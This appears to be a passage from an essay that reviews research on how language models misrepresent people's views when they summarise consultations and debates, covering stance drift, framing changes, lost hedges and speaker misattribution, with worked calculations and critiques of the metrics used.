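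Critics question the machine's goal of producing agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it gives too much weight to agreement, confines people to private participation and reduces their role to writing and rating opinions, without answering one another's arguments. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises similar doubts about what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and whom it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, concludes that endorsement isn't enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a text represents them.

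*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the machine's developers, answers some of these points. It defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another. It is also a proposal that participants can criticise or reject. Working in private protects people from social pressure, and participants in the experiments rarely reported feeling pushed towards a view. The paper acknowledges that people may build less trust and empathy than they would face to face.

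This is a fair defence of the machine as a mediator, but it weakens endorsement as evidence of fidelity. The 2024 paper had already suggested that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they do not entirely share the view it expresses. Someone who endorses a statement for that reason has not confirmed that it reports what they said. If a council published such a statement under the heading "What residents told us", it would be presenting an agreed text as a record of what residents said.

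The 2026 paper also warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included invented ones. A better questionnaire would help with both problems. Contributors could say whether the summary includes their main point, whether it reports that point accurately, and only then whether they agree with the summary as a whole. The residents might all agree with "safe and pleasant for everyone", but the supporters and opponents should say that it leaves out their main point.

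### Letting speakers correct the record

An organiser can learn from a rating that something is wrong, but not what to change. Some systems let people make corrections themselves, though what people can correct varies between systems.

In the Habermas Machine, participants criticise the group statement but cannot see the model's predictions of their preferences. Those predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and the voting rule would count the wrong preferences for them. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues proposes showing participants the predictions so they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask someone a clarifying question when its prediction of their preference is uncertain.

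*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews each user, stores what it learns and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Users can edit how the agent represents them, and the system then recalculates the group's result. This could let users catch an error before it is hidden in a summary of many people's opinions, but it also makes them responsible for checking a text that the agent wrote in their name.

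With Dembrane, a meeting tool, participants correct the analysis together before they leave the room. According to Consultation Guru, the company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 recorded conversations in two years. These figures show that organisers are willing to use the method, but they don't measure how often participants find errors or whether their corrections make the analysis more accurate.

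In a trial by Bridge, a Ukrainian organisation, the team's prompts led Dembrane to prioritise majority opinions, and minority voices got lost. The team concluded that minority perspectives need a separate instruction. The trial was small, but this conclusion is consistent with the results from DeliberationBank, whose prompt also had no such instruction.

Live correction becomes harder as groups grow, because no one in a crowd of 1,000 can judge whether a summary represents everyone else. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting such a crowd into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then across clusters of ten tables, then across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each level. The ten people at a table would be well placed to check their table's statement, but they could not tell whether the final text treated the other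 tables fairly. The researchers have not yet tested this arrangement.

Zaghouani proposes a more formal procedure, also untested. The system would link each clause of a summary to the contributions that seem to support it. To check a link, it would remove a contribution, write the clause again and see whether it changed. Participants could flag any clause that misrepresented them, up to a basic limit of three challenges per round. People from less well represented groups would get more:

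challenges allowed = 3 + 2 × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the group's share of representation. A group with 10% would get 4.8 challenges per person, and one with 60% would get 3.8. One extra challenge seems unlikely to help people who don't notice an error or are reluctant to object.

Zaghouani also proposes choosing statements by a score that goes beyond endorsement. It adds endorsement to measures of how well a statement covers the main groups and the smaller ones, then subtracts a penalty for leaving out important criticism. A bland statement that pleased everyone would lose points for the objections it omitted. But the coverage measures rely on embedding similarity, which is poor at distinguishing support from opposition. The challenges help guard against this, because an opponent who reads a clause can see when it takes the wrong side.

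Every such procedure has to separate corrections from changes of mind. Suppose the resident who wanted early deliveries reads the summary and asks the council to delete the condition. The model may have misstated the resident's comment, or neighbours may have persuaded the resident to drop the condition. The summary should change either way, but the original was wrong only in the first case. If the system overwrites the original summary, an auditor cannot tell which happened. Keeping the resident's comment, the first summary and the reason for the edit would let the auditor count the model's errors separately from the effects of the discussion.

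## Measuring changes of stance and framing

An auditor who has kept the original comments can also check whether the summary changed anyone's position. A summary can mention every resident and invent nothing, yet still present a reluctant supporter of the street closure as an enthusiast. Liu and colleagues test for this kind of stance drift by giving a model a stance to express, then checking whether a second model call recovers the same stance from the resulting text.

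### From a stance to an argument and back

The test uses 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". A model receives a proposition and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It then writes an argument of up to 100 words that fits the stance without naming it. In a separate call, with no access to the first, the same model reads the argument and chooses one of the five stances. Liu and colleagues ran this 100 times for each stance on each proposition, producing 56,000 arguments for each of the nine models.

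The results for each proposition go into a five-by-five table. The rows are the input stances, the columns are the output stances, and each cell gives the probability that the row's stance comes out as the column's. A perfect model would have 1 in the five diagonal cells, where the two stances match, and 0 everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal cells over all the propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2.

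Everything off the diagonal is drift, which the researchers divide into five patterns. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drifted in 40.7% of cases:

| Pattern | What happens to the stance | Share of GPT-5.4's results |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | A mild stance becomes a strong one on the same side | 32.8% |
| Deviation from neutrality | Neutral becomes any other stance | 5.9% |
| Flipping | The stance moves to the opposite side | 1.8% |
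| Moderation | A strong stance becomes a mild one on the same side | 0.2% |
| Moderation to neutral | Any other stance becomes neutral | 0.0% |

With the standard prompts, stance preservation rates ranged from 0.438 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593. Polarisation was the largest pattern for seven of the nine models, and flipping for the other two.

### Three scores from one table

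GPT-5.4's average hides very different results for different stances:

| Stance given | Same stance recovered | Same side, different strength | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The stance preservation rate gives each row equal weight:

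(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

A real public may not divide so evenly. Suppose 40% of residents agree with a proposal, 40% disagree, 20% are neutral and nobody feels strongly. The rate for this public is much lower:

0.4 × 0.147 + 0.4 × 0.136 + 0.2 × 0.703 = 0.25

But if a council cares only about which side people are on, a change of strength doesn't count as an error. The second and third columns of the table then add up to 0.92 on average, and to 0.91 for the mild public.

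GPT-5.4 therefore usually reports correctly which side people are on but exaggerates how strongly those with mild views feel. The rate of 0.593 describes neither fact well, because it depends on how many mild and strong stances the test includes. In the mild public, GPT-5.4 would report a strong view for about two-thirds of residents (0.4 × 0.777 + 0.4 × 0.863 = 0.66), although none of them held one. A councillor relying on these reports would get roughly the right totals for each side, but might wrongly conclude that nobody would accept a compromise such as early deliveries.

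The choice of score also affects how the models rank. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same stance preservation rate, at 0.686 and 0.683. When only the side of the stance has to be preserved, GPT-4.1 scores 0.95 and Llama 0.89, and GPT-5.4 rises from fourth place to second.

### What self-checking and reasoning improve

Liu and colleagues tried several simple ways to raise the stance preservation rate of the small model GPT-4o-mini, such as providing worked examples or shuffling the order of the options. None raised the rate by more than 0.02.

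With GPT-5.4, they added three changes, one at a time. First, in a step they call reflection, they told the model to check that its argument matched the assigned stance and that its chosen stance matched the argument, and to revise if either did not. They then told it to make these checks as an impartial third party. Finally, they raised the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering, to medium.

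| GPT-5.4 configuration | Stance preservation rate | Rate for the mild public | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.593 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Third-party reflection | 0.637 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Third-party reflection and medium reasoning | 0.775 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show that the improvement was almost entirely in conveying how strongly people held their views. The model was much more likely to present a mild view as mild, but it was no better at getting the side right.

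Reflection without the extra reasoning increased the share of "agree" stances that flipped to the opposite side from 7.6% to 25.2% over the two reflection steps. Adding medium reasoning reduced it to 1.0%. However, 39% of neutral stances ended up on a side in the final configuration, compared with 30% under the standard prompts, so a council with many undecided residents might prefer the standard prompts. The researchers did not test reasoning without reflection, so it is unclear whether the reflection prompts contributed anything to the final score.

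### A label is not a comment

The test starts from a label such as "agree" or "agree strongly", and the boundary between these labels is unclear. A resident who mildly supports a closure usually has a reason for not supporting it more strongly, such as a worry about deliveries. The model gets only the word "agree", so it has to invent the reason.

Liu and colleagues point out that polarisation was more common than moderation in all nine models. They argue that if models merely had trouble judging strength, the errors should go in both directions. This is a fair point about the reading stage, but the writing task alone could skew the results towards polarisation. A writer with 100 words to argue for a fuel tax will probably leave out reservations, and an argument without reservations sounds strong. A useful baseline would be to have people write arguments from the same labels and other people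 guess the labels.

Nine people did the second half of the task, but for only one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned". They read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments, 20 for each stance, and chose a stance for each argument. Their majority choice shows where the drift began.

When the assigned stance was "agree", the errors began in the writing, since the majority read all 20 arguments as disagreeing with the proposition. One of them opens by saying that AI should not be abandoned. When the stance was "disagree", GPT-5.4 misread all 20 arguments as "disagree strongly", while the majority recovered the right stance every time. Neutral arguments had five errors in the writing and 13 in the reading.

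Individual people matched the majority choice 74.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because each of them helped determine the majority and the model did not. Comparing each person with the majority of the other eight would be fairer. The proposition is also unusual, because all 20 of its "agree" arguments changed sides, compared with 7.6% across the 112 propositions. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often each stage fails on other topics.

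That matters because the two stages correspond to different uses of AI. A resident who asks a chatbot to write a comment depends on the first stage, while a council that uses a model to sort residents' own comments depends on the second. The human evidence for the second stage covers only this one proposition.

### Drift in people's own writing

Other research starts from text that people wrote. *P3Sum* (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that news summarisers frequently alter an article's political stance.

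*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) examines what happens to a person's argument when models edit it. Three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using feedback from a human expert. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

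Examples like this show that an edit can change a conclusion, but not how often this happens. To investigate that, the researchers compared embeddings of the essays before and after editing. The models' edits shifted the embeddings much further than the students' own revisions did, and in a consistent direction. But embeddings also reflect vocabulary and style, so a large shift doesn't establish that an essay's stance changed.

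In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those used it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been more inclined to let it write for them.

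The drift here is towards neutrality, and the official summaries of Canada's AI consultation also softened some criticism. In the test by Liu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.4 mostly drifted towards the extremes. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since a model told to argue for a side tends to argue strongly, whereas one helping with an open question may set out both sides. A council should therefore test a model on the task it plans to use it for, because a model that exaggerates views in one setting may soften them in another.

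### Framing that is present and framing that changed

A summary can preserve everyone's stance and still influence the reader through its wording, as the street summary did with the phrase "practical concerns". Anyone designing a test for framing has to decide whether to look for such wording in the summary alone or compare the summary with the source.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from 27 models, including GPT-4, Claude and many smaller, older systems. They used a vote among three OpenAI models to decide whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. For one article, the human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary included the phrase "a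 growing scandal".

To check the votes, a linguist labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The experts' labels agreed with the models' votes at 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which is reasonable for such a subjective judgement. Pastorino and Moosavi then used the experts' labels to correct the framing rates. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had voted "not framed". If the models flag 60 of 100 summaries, the corrected rate is:

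(60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) ÷ 100 = 53%

After this correction, larger models often had a higher rate of framed summaries than humans did. The gap was clearest in political news, where about 53% of the human summaries were framed and nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate. In health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded it.

The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on every system's summaries. If they miss more framing in clumsy summaries than in fluent ones, the gap between small and large models will look too big. The expert sample also contained only model-written summaries, so the correction may not work for human-written ones.

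The benchmark's more serious limitation for testing a relay is that it doesn't measure whether a summary changes the source's framing. The BBC article about the meat might itself have described a scandal, in which case the model passed on the framing and the human summary removed it. If a resident calls the street closure "an attack on drivers", a summary that quotes the phrase and attributes it to the resident is faithful, even though it contains loaded language. A summary that says "One resident was concerned about drivers" sounds neutral but changes the framing.

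Overall rates can stay the same even when a model changes the stance or framing of many comments. If 50 of 100 comments use loaded language, and a model removes it from 20 of them and adds it to 20 that had none, the rate is still 50%, although the model has altered 40 people's comments.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compares each summary with its source. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini classed each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the study counted a change of framing when a summary's class differed from its source's.

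| Summarising model | Changed, product reviews | Changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Most changes were to or from neutral. Summaries of reviews often lost the reviews' positive tone, while summaries of interviews shifted between negative and neutral in both directions. At most 4% of review summaries and 0.8% of interview summaries switched between positive and negative.

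The lower figures may largely reflect errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose classifications matched the customer's star rating on 92% of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of cases (1 − 0.92²). A summariser that never changed the tone could then appear to change it about as often as three of these four models did. The errors are probably related, since a review that confuses the judge is likely to have a confusing summary, so there should be fewer false alarms than this. Phi-3-mini's 34.5% is too high to explain this way. The researchers did not check the judge's accuracy on interviews.

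Tone is also only a rough guide to framing. In one of the study's examples, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and decides to return it. The judge classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but the summary mentions both the praise and the return, so it seems a fair account of how the review ends. A summary can also keep a comment's tone but change its point. "The traffic is dreadful, so close the street" and "The closure is dreadful" are both negative, but only the second opposes the closure.

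Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions they measured. For Llama 3 8B's summaries of reviews, making negative words less likely to appear reduced the rate of framing changes the most, from 14.5% to 13.6%. But it also raised, from 7.0% to 18.4%, the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of a review over the middle. It would also be a poor choice for a consultation, because objections tend to contain negative words.

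A cleaner way to measure changes in framing is to introduce them deliberately. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) changes the presentation of a news article while keeping the facts the same, and records every edit. It then asks models to recognise the framing and undo it. Models from three families kept the facts much more easily than they restored the original presentation. So asking a model to make a slanted summary neutral may produce a third version, with accurate facts but an emphasis that nobody chose.

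### Claims that grow in the retelling

A summary can also make a claim broader than its author intended. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on scientific papers and looked for three signs of this. If applied to the street consultation, they might look like this:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
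| A number disappears | "Six of the ten residents supported the closure" | "Residents supported the closure" |
| The past becomes the present | "Shoppers stayed longer during the trial" | "Shoppers stay longer when streets close" |
| A finding becomes advice | "The trial reduced noise" | "The council should close more streets" |

They compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. The table below shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained at least one of these broad forms. Each figure is the increase in that number among the summaries:

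| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

These are net figures. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three, for a net of 45. Forbidding inaccuracies increased net broadening for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about the reason, but an organiser should not assume that asking for accuracy will produce it.

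They also compared three models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The ratio of probabilities is smaller than this odds ratio. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, 68% of the models' would, which is a little over twice the experts' rate.

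Some of the changes they counted are harmless. Scientists often use the present tense for results they consider established, and "residents oppose the closure" is hardly worse than "residents opposed the closure". Lost numbers and added advice matter more in a consultation, because they can produce faults like the inflated "residents" and the phased start in the street summary.

Automated judges may not be very good at catching missing numbers. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific claims, including those that don't specify how many people they apply to, more highly than laypeople or experts did. A judge with the same tendency might accept "Residents support the closure" where a person would ask how many do.

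### Lost hedges in newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the narrower question of whether a rewrite sounds more or less certain than the original. In the street consultation, "I could probably live with the closure" might become "One resident supported the closure", which keeps the resident's side but drops the doubt. This loss of doubt resembles the polarisation that Liu and colleagues found, except that the test starts from a real sentence instead of a label.

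The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the unlabelled original and rewrite and picks the one that sounds more certain, if either does. It then repeats the comparison with the texts in reverse order. If it picks a different text the second time, the pair counts as a tie.

To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs. People agreed with one another only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to what people think on average, but individual readers would dispute many of the shifts it reports.

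In the main experiment, five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, and the certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When the models rewrote the sentences as news, it changed in 44.3% to 75.3%. The judge found a change in 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, although those writers were not working under the same instructions. Rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it.

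The larger models in the follow-up experiment did not all follow that pattern:

| Model | Science news: more certain / less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain / less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% / 31.0% | 16.2% / 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% / 24.0% | 17.4% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% / 19.6% | 15.5% / 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but it mostly strengthened statements about patients. The study also found no meaningful link between whether a model agreed with a claim and whether it strengthened or weakened that claim.

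The original five models also summarised whole academic abstracts, a task closer to a council's consultation summary than the single-sentence tests were. The certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. However, the researchers have not validated the matching step against human judgements.

*SciZoom* (2026) found a similar trend in published machine-learning abstracts, where words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common after language models came into wide use. Writing style may have changed for other reasons, so this result is consistent with the experiments but does not confirm them.

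The advice for avoiding these shifts is inconsistent. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, because it reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a council would have to test both a temperature of 0 and a higher one on its own material.

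Explicit instructions helped more, but many sentences still changed. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. On science news, the share of sentences with a change fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The last instruction also roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, so the models no longer leaned consistently towards certainty. A tester who looked only at the average shift might conclude that the problem had gone away, although around two in five sentences still sounded more or less certain than their authors intended.

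## Checking who is said to have said what

Suppose Councillor Shah supports the street closure in a council debate and Councillor Reed opposes it. The minutes report both arguments accurately, including every hedge, but swap the names. Claim checking can catch the swap if each claim includes its speaker's name. A test that compares the minutes with the debate as a whole can easily miss it, because in both texts one councillor supports the closure and one opposes it.

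### A debate about doughnuts

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene use an invented debate about office spending to show the problem. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this debate with ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, and BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match words by meaning.

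| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the whole text, both measures gave the fair paraphrase the lowest score. A tester who relied on them would choose a summary that reversed two people's opinions over one that reported all three correctly in different words.

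The last column averages the speakers' separate scores. Ringo gets 0 when the summary leaves him out, so if the other two keep the faithful summary's score of 0.77, the average is (0.77 + 0.77 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.51, which matches the published figure. The paraphrase now ranks above both faulty summaries, but only by 0.05 or 0.06, and it is still 0.21 below the faithful one, so a low score could mean that a summary confused the speakers or just that it used different words.

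### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

In a real debate, the tester first has to work out which parts of the summary concern each speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene used Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, for this. Given only the summary and a speaker's name, the model reconstructed that person's contribution, including the issues, positions, arguments and proposals. BERTScore was then used to compare the reconstruction with the original speech. If the minutes had swapped Shah and Reed, the reconstruction would present Shah as an opponent of the closure and should match Shah's real speech poorly.

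BERTScore has two parts, which work like the precision and recall of claims. Precision is high when the words in the rebuilt speech have close matches in the original, and recall is high when the words in the original have close matches in the rebuilt speech. The overall score combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low recall suggests the summary left out much of what a person said, and low precision suggests it attributed statements to them that they did not make.

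When a summary omits a speaker entirely, there is no rebuilt text to assess. The researchers gave such speakers a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, reasoning that a summary can't misrepresent someone it doesn't mention. But this means that omitting speakers raises their group's average precision, so groups that are often omitted look well represented on that measure. Suppose two parties have ten speakers each, and everyone the summary mentions has a precision of 0.7. If it mentions all ten speakers from one party, that party averages 0.7. If it mentions only five from the other, that party averages (5 × 0.7 + 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.85. Calculating precision only for the speakers mentioned would avoid this.

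The rebuilding model can also make mistakes. It might overlook a remark the summary attributes to "her colleague", or fill a gap with information about a politician from its training data. To see how much the choice of model mattered, the researchers rebuilt 147 speeches from seven summaries with four models. The resulting scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.86. Three experts also checked Qwen3's work for 30 speakers and put its accuracy at 96%.

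These checks suggest that the method works well on average. But 30 speakers across seven party groups is only about four per group, which is too few to show whether the errors are spread evenly across the groups. If Qwen3 were worse at rebuilding speeches by members of one party, the resulting errors would look like bias in the summaries.

### Losing the middle of the debate

The main experiment used 1,242 speeches by 708 members of the European Parliament, from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006. The researchers chose that period because they needed official translations to compare languages, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them for its debates. Five models summarised every debate in four ways, using each method once on the original languages and once on the English translation, which produced 2,000 summaries.

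A regression estimated how a speaker's score depended on when they spoke, with *x* running from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, summarising a whole debate at once, it was:

z = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start, the predicted score is 0.46. Halfway through, z is −1.55 and the score falls to 0.17. It recovers slightly to 0.22 at the end. The same calculation with the published coefficients for the other models gives the middle column below:

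| Model | Whole debate at once: start / middle / end | Speech by speech, then by theme: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

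Every model except GPT-5 had a significant dip in the middle. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many of those in between. However, DeliberationBank's summaries of separate written opinions showed no such order effect.

Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly reduce the order effect in any of them. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse. The predicted score fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for a speaker at the start and from 0.42 to 0.28 for one in the middle, perhaps because the model mentioned more people but said less about each.

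Breaking up the task did help. The model first summarised each speech separately, using a template with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together, and so on, before combining these summaries into one text. The right-hand column shows the result. With Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the start and the middle shrank from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because middle speakers gained and partly because early speakers lost.

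A shorter version, which went straight from the summaries of individual speeches to the final text, was less reliable. It removed GPT-5's small order effect but made Phi-4's much worse. The predicted score for Phi-4's last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score in the middle stayed at 0.08. Summarising each speech first therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, and an organiser should rerun the order test after changing the procedure.

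The template may have raised the longer procedure's scores a little, because the rebuilding model looked for the same four things the template requires. But that should raise scores for speakers throughout the debate, so it doesn't explain why the scores became more even.

### Languages and parties

Speakers of languages with fewer written resources fared worse, although speaking order had a larger effect. The researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough measure of how much text in that language the models had learned from. The penalty remained when the models worked from the official English translations, which the researchers had not expected. Summarising speech by speech did little to reduce it.

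Cunningham, Cross and Greene suggest that the official translations may have lost information, since the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language. The scoring method, BERTScore, is another possible cause. It used a multilingual embedding model to compare an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. If that model is worse at matching Estonian with English than French with English, Estonian speakers will get lower scores however good the summary is. The researchers acknowledge that such models have limitations with less common languages, and they had few speeches in those languages. Scoring each official translation against its original would show how much of the penalty exists before summarisation.

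Speakers from left-of-centre parties scored higher in summaries by both Claude models and by Phi-4. For Phi-4, the gap was measurable only with the step-by-step methods, because its ordinary summaries omitted so many speakers from every party. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members had said. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from omission, not misrepresentation. The evidence for omission is stronger than the evidence against misrepresentation, because the rule for omitted speakers could have hidden a difference in precision.

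Differences between the speeches could explain some or all of the party gap. The regression adjusts for when a person spoke, but not for the length, language or content of the speech. If a summary gives two people three lines each, it will usually capture more of a one-minute speech than a four-minute one. A party whose members spoke briefly would then get higher recall even if the model had no political preference. Concrete proposals are also easier to summarise than historical digressions, and parties may differ in how much of each their speeches contain. The 13 older models favoured left-leaning tweets but right-leaning news outlets, which is another reason to suspect that the results depend on the material as well as its politics.

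The researchers already have the data to check two of these explanations. They could add length and language to the regression and compare speakers within the same debate. If left-of-centre speakers still had an advantage, political bias would be a more likely cause. If not, the summaries would still cover the parties unequally, but the remedy might be to adjust the space given to each speech instead of changing the model.

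### Errors that enter before the summary

The European Parliament publishes transcripts with the speakers' names, but most meetings have only a recording. Software then has to transcribe the speech and work out who spoke when, which is called diarisation. For diarisation, it usually estimates how many people are present and groups stretches of speech with similar voices. If the software detects only five voices in a meeting of six, it puts two people under one label, and the summarising model can't reliably separate them.

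*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 transcription systems that nine teams entered in two research competitions. It found that mistakes in counting speakers were especially damaging, because later steps build on the count. Its error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. A correct word credited to the wrong person counts as two errors, a missing word for the real speaker and an extra word for the other person. If the software hears all 100 words of a conversation correctly but credits 20 to the wrong person, the error rate is 40%.

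On recordings of short office meetings with four to eight people, the error rate ranged from about 11% for the best system to about 70% for the worst. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise each system's transcripts in about 200 words, with instructions to say who said what, and had GPT-4o grade the summaries. The grades hardly differed, even between the best system and those with error rates above 50%.

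Cornell and colleagues take this as a sign that language models recover well from faulty transcripts. That is plausible for missing words, which a model can often guess from context. But the researchers also tested deliberately damaged transcripts, including one set with the right words and randomly assigned speakers. Grades dropped clearly only for the two sets in which they had deleted half the words. A model can't recover the right names from random labels, except where someone addresses a colleague by name. The grading more likely gave too little weight to who said what, as ROUGE and BERTScore did in the doughnut debate.

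The grades partly reflected the problem. GPT-4o's score for factual consistency correlated at −0.54 with the transcripts' error rate, so summaries of worse transcripts tended to score lower. In early trials without the instruction to name speakers, the researchers found no appreciable correlation, because the summaries were too generic. A council that wants to test attribution therefore has to ask for names in the summary and then check them separately.

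Attribution becomes harder when an assistant keeps records across several meetings. Standard scoring matches the software's labels to real people separately for each recording. Suppose the software labels Shah "A" and Reed "B" in March, then swaps the labels in April. Each transcript gets a perfect score, but anyone who searches both months for A's promises will get a mixture of Shah's and Reed's. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) instead requires one set of matches for all the recordings. If Shah and Reed said equal amounts in both months, half the words would count as misattributed. The paper also points out that misattributing a word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, whereas omitting it only makes the record less complete.

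### Ten ways to misreport a conversation

Even with a perfect transcript, the summary can get the speakers wrong. *What's under the hood* (2024), a study of meeting summaries, uses one category for both crediting a statement to the wrong participant and failing to mention the participant at all. DIAL-SUMMER, a catalogue of errors by Ramnath and colleagues, separates the two. It has five error types for speakers and turns, and five for what someone said within a turn.

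Suppose Shah tells a meeting that the trial closure cut traffic by a third, and asks the council to let lorries in before nine. Reed agrees, provided the disabled parking bay stays.

| Error type | What the summary might say |
|---|---|
| Wrong order of turns | Reed raised the parking bay, and Shah then asked about lorries |
| Missed turn | Nothing about Reed |
| Speaker misattribution | Reed asked the council to let lorries in before nine |
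| Assumption about identity | Shah said *he* wanted early deliveries, though nobody mentioned Shah's gender |
| Viewpoint distortion | The trial cut traffic by a third |
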